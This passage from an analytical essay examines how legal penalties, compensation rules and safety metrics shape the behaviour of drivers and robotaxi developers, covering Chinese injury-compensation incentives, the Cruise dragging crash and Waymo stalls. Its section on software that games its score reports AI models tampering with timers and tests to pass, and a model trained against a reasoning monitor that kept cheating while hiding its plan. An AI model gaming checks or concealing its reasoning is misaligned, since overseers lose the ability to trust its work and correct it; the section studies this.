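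The court cases are better evidence than the saying. In October 2010 Yao Jiaxin, a music student in Xi'an, hit a cyclist named Zhang Miao with his car and then stabbed her to death. Shine's *Stabbing student sentenced to death* reports that the court found he feared she would remember his number plate and cause him trouble. The World's *China* reported in June 2011 that he said she and her family might "badger me and my family endlessly for compensation". The court ordered him to pay her family 45,498.50 yuan, about $7,000, and the state executed him.

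Yao's case is good evidence of the motive, but he had two reasons to kill the victim. A death may cost a driver less in compensation than an injury, and a dead victim cannot identify the driver. In the earlier formula for expected liability, killing her lowered both the size of the award and the chance of a successful claim. Equal compensation for death and injury would have removed only the first reason.

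Other cases are less clear. In Taizhou in 2006, a driver drove over an elderly woman five times, and the court accepted that he had taken her for a bag of rubbish. He got three years for negligence. The same year, a driver in Dujiangyan ran over a three-year-old boy twice. He first said that he had been trying to free the child from the wheels, but under interrogation he confessed to intentional murder, according to The China Project's *The laws that prompt motorists to kill injured accident victims*.

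The fact-checking site Snopes considered Sant's article weakly supported. A video can show a car running over someone repeatedly, but not whether the driver was trying to save money, panicking or drunk. One of the clips came from Russia. The article described six filmed cases over roughly a decade, and Snopes found no report of a driver admitting to such a killing, though the Dujiangyan confession seems to be one. Snopes also noted that people tell the same story about drivers in the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, as happens with urban legends.

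Sant later explained that by "fairly common" he meant that cases recur through the year, not that they make up a large share of crashes. He estimated that a new allegation surfaces about once a month, and guessed that the true rate, including undiscovered cases, was at least one every two weeks, or 26 killings a year. *Deadlier Road Accidents?* (Aney and Ho, 2018) cites a police count of 98,738 road deaths in China in 2005, so even Sant's guess would amount to about one road death in 3,800.

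A few drivers have probably killed someone to avoid paying for an injury, but the evidence that many have is poor. Most drivers who injure someone evidently don't go on to kill them, even where the saying is well known. This fits the earlier point that human drivers have other reasons not to kill.

### How Chinese courts price a death and an injury

The incentive itself is easier to establish than the killings. China's Supreme People's Court issued compensation rules in December 2003 that took effect in May 2004. Aney and Ho describe the formulas. Let *A* be average yearly income in the area and let *C* be a number of years, which is 20 for a victim under 60 and falls to 5 for one over 75. Leaving out payments to dependants, which apply in both cases, a driver at fault owes

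$$\text{death: } AC+0.5A\qquad\qquad\text{disability: } ABC+M+W+N.$$

The 0.5*A* is for the funeral. *B* is the grade of disability, from 10% to 100%, *M* is medical bills, *W* is lost wages and *N* is nursing, which can cover a carer's income for up to 20 years. For total disability *B* is 100%, so the main payment is the same as for a death, but the total is higher because of the medical bills, lost wages and nursing.

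The rules also used a lower income figure for rural victims. In a post on legal reform, Dongyu Sun describes a 2005 crash in Chongqing that killed three schoolgirls travelling together. The truck driver's employer paid more than 200,000 yuan to each of two families but offered 80,000 to the third, whose daughter had a rural household registration.

Since 1 May 2022, courts have used urban figures to calculate everyone's payments for death, disability and dependants, according to China Daily's *Urban-rural gap in personal injury compensation closed* (2022). The article does not list nursing among the changes. Yearly income in Gansu province was 36,187 yuan in towns and 11,433 yuan in the countryside, according to official figures in Shandan County Government's *关于印发2022年甘肃省道路交通事故人身损害赔偿有关费用计算标准的通知* (2022). The table applies both rules to a rural victim under 60. It assumes an invented nursing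 cost of 50,000 yuan a year for 20 years and leaves out medical bills, lost wages and the funeral.

| | Old rural standard | Urban standard for all |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 228,660 yuan | 723,740 yuan |
| Total disability with 20 years of nursing | 1,228,660 yuan | 1,723,740 yuan |
| Saved if the victim dies | 1,000,000 yuan | 1,000,000 yuan |

The reform tripled the compensation for a rural death but did not change the gap between compensation for death and for total disability. It still helps, because a driver at the scene does not know how badly the victim is hurt. Suppose the victim will either be totally disabled or recover with a 10% disability and no need for nursing. Under the old standard, death was cheaper on average than survival if the chance of total disability was above 17%. The new standard raised that threshold to 39%. Including medical bills would lower both figures.

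All of this leaves out prison and execution, which make deliberate killing a terrible bargain for anyone who expects the police to find out.

Insurance did little to reduce the incentive. In the period that Aney and Ho studied, compulsory insurance paid at most 50,000 yuan for a death and 8,000 yuan for medical bills when the driver was at fault. In 43 court cases they examined, insurers paid 35.4% of the compensation on average, leaving drivers to pay much of the rest.

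The newest rules, which have 12 articles, took effect on 30 June 2026. LexisNexis' *SPC Issues Interpretation on the Application of Law in Adjudicating Cases on* (2026) lists borrowed cars, opened doors and the calculation of compensation among their subjects, but mentions no change to the compensation paid for a death or for nursing.

Taiwan has its own law, and causing a severe injury remains expensive there. In 2020 a truck turned illegally across a motorcyclist's path and left him in a vegetative state. A court set the damages at NT$44.8 million (roughly $1.4 million), including lifetime care, according to UDN's *台積電工程師遭撞成植物人 司機雇主賠4480萬 法官：分紅屬經常性薪資*. The driver and his employer could still appeal. Sant believes that Taiwan has largely ended deliberate killings since the early 2000s, but can't say whether better policing, traffic courts or easier claims for the families of the dead caused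 the decline. If he is right about the decline, it did not happen because injuring someone became cheaper.

### Fewer crashes, more of them deadly

Aney and Ho looked for the effect in official statistics. China's first national road safety law took effect in May 2004, at the same time as the compensation rules. The law made liability insurance compulsory, introduced penalty points, banned drink-driving and presumed the driver liable when a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. If drivers were killing victims to save money, the new liability should have given more of them a reason to do so.

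Aney and Ho used data from 30 provinces from 2000 to 2007 and estimated the law's effect as the change in road accidents minus the change in fires. They chose fires as the control group because the law did not apply to them, but the same economic growth and local officials affected both. Comparing only road accidents before and after the law would have mixed its effect with those of changes in the economy and policing.

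| Outcome | Estimated change | Relative to the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 10,000 people | −3.04 | −47% |
| Deaths per 10,000 people | −0.076 | −8.8% |
| Injuries per 10,000 people | −0.77 | −18% |
| Deaths per 100 accidents | +10.2 | +57% |
| Injuries per 100 accidents | +33.6 | +45% |

Accidents became less frequent, but deaths per accident rose. Aney and Ho give three reasons to doubt that deliberate killing explains this. First, killing injured people should reduce injuries per accident, but these rose. Second, the incentive to kill should be stronger in provinces where health care costs more, but deaths per accident did not rise more in those provinces and may have risen less. Third, the victims should be pedestrians and cyclists, but national figures show no clear rise in deaths per accident for either group and a sharp rise for motor vehicles.

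They suggest that careful drivers responded more to the law than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful drivers have 1,000 crashes a year, of which 10% are fatal, and dangerous drivers have 500, of which 30% are fatal. That is 250 fatal crashes out of 1,500, or 17%. If the law cuts each group's crashes to 400, then 160 out of 800 are fatal, or 20%, so a larger share of crashes is fatal even though both groups crash less.

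A change in reporting could also contribute. The law required drivers to report only accidents that injured somebody or damaged public property, so they could settle minor collisions privately. If more drivers did so, the recorded accidents would be more severe on average. Aney and Ho, however, expect that the harsher penalties for fleeing increased reporting.

Aney and Ho's argument is evidence against a mass outbreak of killing, which they set out to test, but not against a smaller number of cases. If there were about 430,000 accidents a year after the reform, Sant's 26 killings would add less than 0.01 deaths per 100 accidents. The standard error on their main estimate is 1.1 per 100, so there would have had to be roughly 9,000 killings a year to distinguish them from chance variation.

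If drivers were already killing victims at a steady rate in 2000, a before-and-after comparison would also miss it. The test based on health care prices is weaker than it looks because it uses a price index, which usually measures how fast prices rise rather than how high they are. Only records of individual crashes, with video and medical reports, could show how often drivers hit the same person twice and why.

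### Speeding steps, late parents and no-fault insurance

People exploit penalties more readily when the stakes are small. Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2018), in *Bunching on the Autobahn*, studied speeding in Germany, where the penalty rises in steps. At the time, driving 20 km/h over the limit outside towns carried a €30 fine, while 21 km/h over carried a €70 fine and a penalty point. In data on more than 150,000 speeding tickets, they found that drivers clustered just below the steps, but only modestly. Such a driver treats the schedule much as Holmes's bad man would, though speedometer errors and traffic make it hard to aim for an exact speed.

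*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, found that parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine for lateness, the opposite of what a simple cost model predicts. They observed ten centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. Lateness at the six centres roughly doubled within a few weeks and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in week 17.

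If parents had cared only about money, they would have been late more often before the fine, when lateness was free. Guilt had presumably kept them punctual, and the fine let them feel that they had paid for the teacher's time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had not known how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was small. This second explanation applies more easily to a company. A robotaxi developer that is unsure whether blocking a fire engine endangers its permit may be more cautious than one that knows it faces only a $10,000 fine.

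The experiment is convincing about those centres because it had a control group and the change was large. But late pickups put nobody in physical danger, and a parent who tolerates a late pickup may still be horrified by an injury.

Under no-fault insurance, which many American states adopted in the 1970s, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, and the law limits lawsuits over less serious ones. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, and estimated that reducing drivers' liability in this way raised road deaths by about 6%. David Loughran's 2001 study for the RAND Corporation found no significant effect, so the question is not settled.

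Even if the 6% figure is right, it means that drivers who paid less for crashes took less care overall, not that they chose a worse outcome over a better one. Families could generally still sue over a death, so if drivers had been comparing penalties, no-fault laws should have made them more eager to avoid deaths relative to injuries.

### Parking tickets and planner weights

Waymo's parking record is the most common example of a robotaxi company treating fines as a price. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the company received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024. The Polish technology site Geekweek reports that the tickets were worth $65,000 and that Waymo paid them as a normal cost of doing business, but it gives the count as more than 589 and wrongly places the tickets in California's capital.

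The tickets averaged about $110 each, and Waymo received fewer than two a day. Waymo told the Post that its cars sometimes stop briefly in a loading zone to let passengers out if the alternative is a congested main road or a spot far from their destination. So some of the illegal stops were apparently deliberate trade-offs, and the fines were too small to prevent them. They may even have been good choices, since opening a car door on a busy main road is dangerous. The tickets are fair evidence that a developer will tolerate small penalties, but no evidence that it would accept an injury because the damages were low.

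Delivery companies are a clearer case of firms paying to break a rule. New York City has let them pay reduced parking fines if they give up the right to contest their tickets. This makes the companies' costs predictable and spares the city thousands of hearings, but their drivers continue to double-park.

The best evidence on serious harm is old and concerns ordinary cars. In a 1973 memo, Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, assumed that up to 500 people a year died in fuel fires in the company's cars and that each death cost $200,000. He divided the total by 41 million cars and got about $2.40 per car. This is an expected liability calculation, with a value for a life far below today's official figure. General Motors denied that the memo had influenced its designs. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had seen it awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, though the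 judge later cut the sum to about $1.2 billion.

No developer is known to have put damages into an automated vehicle's planner. A patent that Google obtained in 2014 comes closest. It describes a car that, when deciding whether to move within its lane for a better view, multiplies the probability of each bad event by a "risk magnitude". In its example, hitting a pedestrian has the largest magnitude. This is the structure Casey predicted, but the magnitudes are illustrative and the patent does not base them on court awards. Companies also often patent things they never build.

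Critics have similarly suspected Tesla of having Autopilot switch off just before a crash to leave the human with the blame. In 2022 NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. Software that disengages when it can no longer interpret the scene would produce the same pattern. Switching off at the last moment would also not keep a crash out of the statistics, because Tesla counts any crash within five seconds of Autopilot switching off, and NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds.

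A developer that weighed damages would have good reasons not to disclose it, so the lack of public evidence does little to show that none do. Its cost functions are trade secrets, and an outsider would normally see them only through a lawsuit or a regulator's demand.

### Software that games its score

The evidence on trained systems is much stronger, although most of it comes from language models writing computer code. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not regard these figures as robust, but such a large difference suggests that the model cheated on a good share of the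 longest tasks.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was asked to make a program run faster, in some runs it tampered with the timer instead. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks but 30.4% on another. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could see exactly how the scoring worked in the second set. When asked afterwards whether its cheating was what the user had wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten.

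*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

Penalising cheating can also train a system to hide it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting, and penalised it when the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan. The penalty reduced the chance of detection more than it reduced cheating. A severe sanction may similarly lead a company to hide a crash.

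These results show that training can produce systems that exploit a flawed score, even when the system can report that the score's author wanted something else, but they do not show that robotaxis do this. A coding model can often reach the files that determine its score, while a car on the road cannot edit the law or its own training. However, a planner whose score penalises a worse outcome less can exploit that difference without tampering, simply by maximising the score correctly.

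The public leaderboard for CARLA, a free simulator used in driving research, can reward a car for stopping early, as *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin et al., 2024) pointed out. The leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route a car completes by a factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Suppose a car would hit another vehicle four times, at even intervals, over a full route. It scores 100 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 13 if it finishes, but 50 × 0.6² = 18 if it stops halfway, after two collisions.

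The penalty per collision also falls as collisions accumulate. A car that finishes the route loses 40 points for its first collision and about 9 for its fourth, though both may do the same damage. A system trained on this score would have less reason to avoid a crash after it had already had a few. The people who published this flaw were looking for it, but a developer whose training score contained the same flaw might see only a car that stopped more often than expected.

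Developers don't publish the facts needed to tell whether any robotaxi has learned to exploit a legal penalty, including whether legal penalties enter the training score at all. The earlier findings of Knox and colleagues make flawed scores plausible, but the scores they examined came from academic papers. Even software that only copies people could pick up their responses to penalties, such as some German motorists' habit of driving just below the speed at which the next higher penalty begins.

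## When obeying a safety rule or metric causes harm

Rules and metrics can also cause harm when nobody is trying to exploit them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. Goodhart's law is better known in anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

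Obeying a safety rule or metric can cause harm because of cheating, but also because the rule or metric may track safety only under ordinary conditions. A stationary car is usually safer than a moving one, so it makes sense to require a car to stop when its software is uncertain. But stopping does harm if the car blocks an ambulance behind it, or if a thousand other cars stop for the same reason at the same moment.

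A larger penalty helps when a developer breaks a good rule because the existing penalty is too small to deter it. But if the rule is wrong for the situation, raising the penalty gives the developer more reason to follow it and cause the harm.

### The Cruise crash

The best-documented example is the crash that led to the end of Cruise's driverless service. Cruise commissioned two reports on it and filed them with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported on what Cruise told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reported on the crash itself. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports and disputes some of their conclusions.

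At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, carried her for more than a second and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

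| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software orders braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
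| +5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent thought the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. It calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed, to prevent it. A human driver takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to an expected hazard.

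Koopman replies that a computer could have braked in time. On Exponent's figures, this is true only if the software had recognised her and ordered full braking with no delay. His stronger point concerns the seconds before, when the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. It did so because a learned model predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. A slower car would have had more time to stop, and Californian law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is necessary for the pedestrian's safety.

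### The perception error and the pull-over rule

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used to locate the collision detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it drove on.

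According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. But when choosing a response, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Cruise's rule therefore allowed a car that might have just hit someone to drive on before any human had looked, provided the software classified the impact as a side impact.

Accurate perception would have kept the car still and prevented the dragging. So would a rule to wait for a human, even with the perception error. The rule is the more robust correction because it does not depend on sensors that poorly detect what is under the car. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, while it was already pulling over, and one of them later described hearing the bumps.

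According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company updated the collision software in 950 driving systems so that a car in the same situation would stay put. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At Waymo's current mileage in California, a fault that common would cause such a collision between once a month and once every nine months.

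Cruise said the manoeuvre was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, usually stopped state that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue. Koopman points out that the SAE definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk may not be minimal. The car had already stopped after 1.78 seconds, and the definition did not require it to look for a better place. The harm therefore came from Cruise's own rule, which was designed to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision.

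Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged this design. Exponent reviewed Cruise's criteria for where a car could pull over, but that passage is redacted in the public version of its report, so his suggestion remains a guess. If he is right, pressure to reduce the visible harm of blocked streets made a rarer and much worse harm more likely.

### What Cruise told regulators

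More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections probably kept federal and DMV officials from seeing it properly. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging, although it was recorded as the "biggest issue" in notes from their own preparatory meeting. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video that afternoon and discussed the dragging with the company.

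NHTSA also received a copy of the video that day, but its *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it filed on 3 and 11 October and first included it on 3 November.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the firm was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and had not interviewed the regulators. The criminal case makes the conclusion look weaker still. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced that Cruise was charged with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise resolved the charge through a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

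Cruise's penalties of $1.5 million from NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case were for its reports, not for the dragging. So was the $112,500 it paid to settle with the Public Utilities Commission, after first offering $75,000. Fortune reported that the injured woman received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. If so, the injury cost Cruise several times as much as the three penalties together.

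### Why stopping looks safe to software

A stopped car is unlikely to hit anyone, and if another driver runs into it, that driver will often get the blame. The delay it causes is spread over many people, who rarely complain to the developer, let alone sue. A cost function based on the car's own crashes and its passenger's journey omits most of that delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's software has low confidence about how to handle a junction. Driving on carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100,000 crash, an expected cost of $1. Waiting two minutes for advice costs the passenger 50 cents' worth of time, so the software waits. But if 20 drivers are stuck behind the car and each loses 60 cents' worth of time, waiting costs $12.50 in all. A developer can cause this result unintentionally by counting the crash risk carefully and ignoring most of the cost of waiting.

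### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes. The figure of 1,500 seems high and may count some cars more than once, because Republic World (2025) put Waymo's entire American fleet at just over 2,500 at the time.

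Waymo's rule of treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop was sensible. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that, by Waymo's count, its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals during the power cut. But sometimes a car would also ask remote staff to confirm its choice, which takes a few seconds on an ordinary evening.

In a hypothetical example, 40 remote workers each take one minute to handle a request. If three cars request help at once, none waits. If 1,200 do, the last one waits about half an hour. Meanwhile, the stopped cars block others, including robotaxis that may then request help too. Testing one car at a time would not reveal these delays or the extra requests they cause.

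Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports a similar explanation from Koopman, that so many cars requested help at once that they overwhelmed the staff. Mobile phone networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been unable to reach anyone. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. The disabled lights would have slowed traffic anyway, but they do not explain why people had to retrieve the cars.

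A developer can make the rule on waiting for a human depend on what the car is unsure about, since always waiting or never waiting would do harm. After hitting something that might be a person, the car should stay still until somebody has checked, as Cruise's car should have done. At a dark traffic light, it should be able to proceed carefully without help. Waymo's cars waited too long for a human during the power cut.

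### Ambulances in Austin and Dallas

At about 2 am on 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger stopped across a street as an ambulance approached. *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reported that the robotaxi blocked the road for more than a minute and that the ambulance turned around. A police officer got in and drove the robotaxi away, according to *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (Axios, 2026). The emergency medical service said the delay had no significant effect on patient care (*Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Obstructed Ambulance Responding to Austin Mass Shooting*, AI Incident Database, 2026).

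Axios counted 172 Waymo incidents recorded on Austin's dashboard since July 2024. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that automated vehicles in Austin had also blocked traffic, ignored police officers and illegally passed school buses. Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so Austin can do little more than record such complaints. Waymo declined to attend a public meeting about the ambulance because it had already briefed officials privately (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

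A later case in Dallas seems to have lasted longer. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked crews for more than three minutes after a fatal gas explosion, though it is a machine-written summary and so only weak evidence. A remote worker reportedly delayed moving the car by asking a police officer for identification. If the summary is accurate, the identity check was another sensible precaution that failed in an emergency. A company should not let any stranger who claims to be a police officer redirect its cars, but when an officer is standing beside a fire, it could move the car first and check identification afterwards.

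Both delays were far shorter than the 30 minutes California will allow before its new fine applies, so a time limit chosen for ordinary breakdowns would not have penalised either.

### Miles per disengagement

For years, the most quoted safety figure for automated vehicles was miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when a test car's software gives up control or the human safety driver takes over. California required companies to report disengagements every year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

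Let *f* be the number of dangerous mistakes the software makes in 100,000 miles, and let *t* be the share that the safety driver corrects by taking over. If every uncorrected mistake leads to a crash, then

$$\text{disengagements}=f\,t\qquad\qquad\text{crashes}=f\,(1-t).$$

A company can improve its figure by making better software, which lowers *f*, or by discouraging its drivers from taking over, which lowers *t*. The numbers below are invented.

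| | Mistakes | Share corrected | Disengagements | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 98% | 98 | 2 |
| Better software | 50 | 98% | 49 | 1 |
| Reluctant drivers | 100 | 49% | 49 | 51 |

Both changes double the miles per disengagement, but the second causes 49 more crashes. No company would tolerate that many, so the real effect would be smaller and harder to notice. A company could also improve its figure innocently by testing on easier roads, or by persuading nervous drivers not to take over when the car is driving well. The figure does not distinguish any of these changes from better software.

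Koopman thinks a safety driver in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging. In a test car, that intervention would have counted against the company's record.

In 2025 the California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, and the rules it adopted in April 2026 appear to keep that change. The old reports covered only testing, so they already left out Waymo's commercial rides. The new measures are closer to harm, though a penalty tied to hard braking could discourage companies from programming cars to brake hard when they should.

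### What the federal crash order counts

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. At the time of the Cruise crash, a company had to file its first report within one day. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 allows five days for serious crashes, such as those in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Developers of automated vehicles must also report less serious crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. For driver-assistance systems, companies must report only the more serious crashes.

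Any such threshold affects the statistics. A crash that causes a $900 bumper repair no longer appears in them, so a fleet's count could have fallen after June 2025 even if its driving had not improved. A company also has some discretion in estimating whether the damage will cost $900 or $1,100. This matters little for studies of deaths but a lot for rates that divide all reported crashes by miles driven. The order also does not require companies to report those miles. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise did, by zip code, but it applied only to that company.

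A crash counts in the statistics if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without this rule, the statistics could leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact. Many of the Tesla crashes in which Autopilot stopped controlling the car shortly before impact would be missing, whether or not anyone intended that.

The order misses most of the harm from stalled cars because a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything usually doesn't count as a crash. If a fleet stops more readily, its crash count may fall while delays to emergency services rise. Cruise's settlement offer to California's Public Utilities Commission included extra reporting on minimal risk conditions as well as collisions, which would help fill the gap.

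### Handing control back before a crash

A developer can also reduce its liability by returning control to a human. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system detects a hazard it cannot handle well. If it brakes, there is a 20% chance of a $1 million crash that the developer must pay for. If it instead hands over control one second before a possible impact, the chance of a crash rises to 50%, but the human is liable. The developer's expected cost falls from $200,000 to zero, while the expected harm rises from $200,000 to $500,000.

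One second is of almost no use to the human. Exponent allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop from about 18 mph. Someone who has been reading would probably need longer to respond.

The law can remove this incentive by keeping the developer liable for a fixed period after handover. If that period is 30 seconds, the late handover in the example costs the developer $500,000, so braking is cheaper. A developer could avoid the rule by handing over 31 seconds before the hazard, but this would be a much smaller problem because the human would have time to react. The human would still need some responsibility during the 30 seconds, or they would have little legal reason to take over promptly.

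An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Federal investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but alerted the safety driver only about 0.2 seconds before. Uber had delayed the software's response by a second to avoid braking for false alarms, not to shift blame, and it expected the driver to watch the road throughout. The driver, who had been streaming a television show, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although its system had given the driver almost no warning.

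Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car that needs a person to take over must issue a "transition demand". The car must give the person enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime and cope if they do not respond. The person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives until that time runs out, and then has a driver's responsibilities again. This should protect people from sudden handovers once the full scheme is running.

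In Britain, a crash victim usually claims compensation from the vehicle's insurer, whether the human or the software was driving. If the software was at fault, the insurer can then try to recover the money from the developer. A late handover to the human therefore saves the developer money only if the insurer cannot establish what caused the crash.

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which applies in Europe and Japan, normally requires the system to give the driver at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop the car. German law also requires the vehicle to give enough warning and to record when control changes hands. The United States has no equivalent national rule. Many states treat an engaged system as the driver, but leave courts to decide who is responsible just after it disengages. Widen and Koopman's proposed protection for humans during a handover would fill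 part of that gap.

Although a robotaxi has no human driver to blame, a person may still have to drive it. During an emergency in Austin, a police officer had to move one himself, presumably without any training in how to operate it. If he had hit somebody, a court would have had to decide how much of the blame belonged to the robotaxi company.

### Comparing the four views

Supporters of full-cost liability would expect developers to neglect harms they do not pay for. This fits the blocked ambulances, where the company saves on remote staff and other people bear most of the delay. It fits the dragging less well, because Cruise could expect to pay for a serious injury and gained nothing from causing one. Higher damages might have led Cruise to test its collision software more thoroughly, but there is no sign that it had decided an injury would cost less than fixing the software.

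The careful-driver standard identifies the fault in that case most clearly. Exponent accepted that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. A careful driver would also have cleared the way for the ambulance in Austin. The standard works less well for the power cut, because a driver who hesitates briefly at a dark junction is being careful. The company was careless to send out so many cars that would need the same help, with too few people to provide it, but a court would notice this only if it judged the company's planning as well as the driving.

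Cruise's response offers some support for permits. Its leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October but kept the fleet running. The company paused all driverless operations on 26 October, two days after the DMV suspended its permit, and listed the suspension among its reasons. But Cruise also finished its own risk assessment on the 26th, so the suspension may not have been decisive. Permits may also have contributed to the crash if, as Koopman suspects, Cruise designed its cars to pull over readily because officials kept complaining about blocked streets.

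The fourth view, that developers should change the machine's objective, best explains how these incidents began. In each, the software apparently followed an instruction that usually reduces risk, such as clearing the lane or asking for confirmation, in a situation its designers had not allowed for. This could have happened without anyone trying to save money on damages. But a better objective would not have made Cruise describe the crash honestly or given Waymo more remote staff during the power cut.

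## How a penalty schedule can be drafted and tested

Legal rules can fail in unforeseen situations, just as Cruise's rule to pull over did. Two lines of a penalty schedule can each seem reasonable but together make the worse of two outcomes cheaper. Drafters can look for such pairs and fix them before the schedule takes effect.

### Marginal deterrence

Marginal deterrence, given earlier as a reason not to revoke a permit for every serious incident, requires a heavier penalty for each worse outcome. The principle is centuries old, and *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) gives the best-known example: a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

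A flat fine has the same flaw. If a robotaxi company owes $3,000 whenever one of its cars blocks a fire engine, it owes the full amount after the first second, and blocking the engine for another hour adds nothing to the fine.

Stigler's condition for avoiding this compares the expected penalty with the offender's gain. Let *x* be the size of the offence, *G*(*x*) the gain from it, *F*(*x*) the penalty and *q*(*x*) the chance of having to pay. A larger offence never pays better than a smaller one if

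$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[q(x)\,F(x)\big]\;\ge\;G'(x).$$

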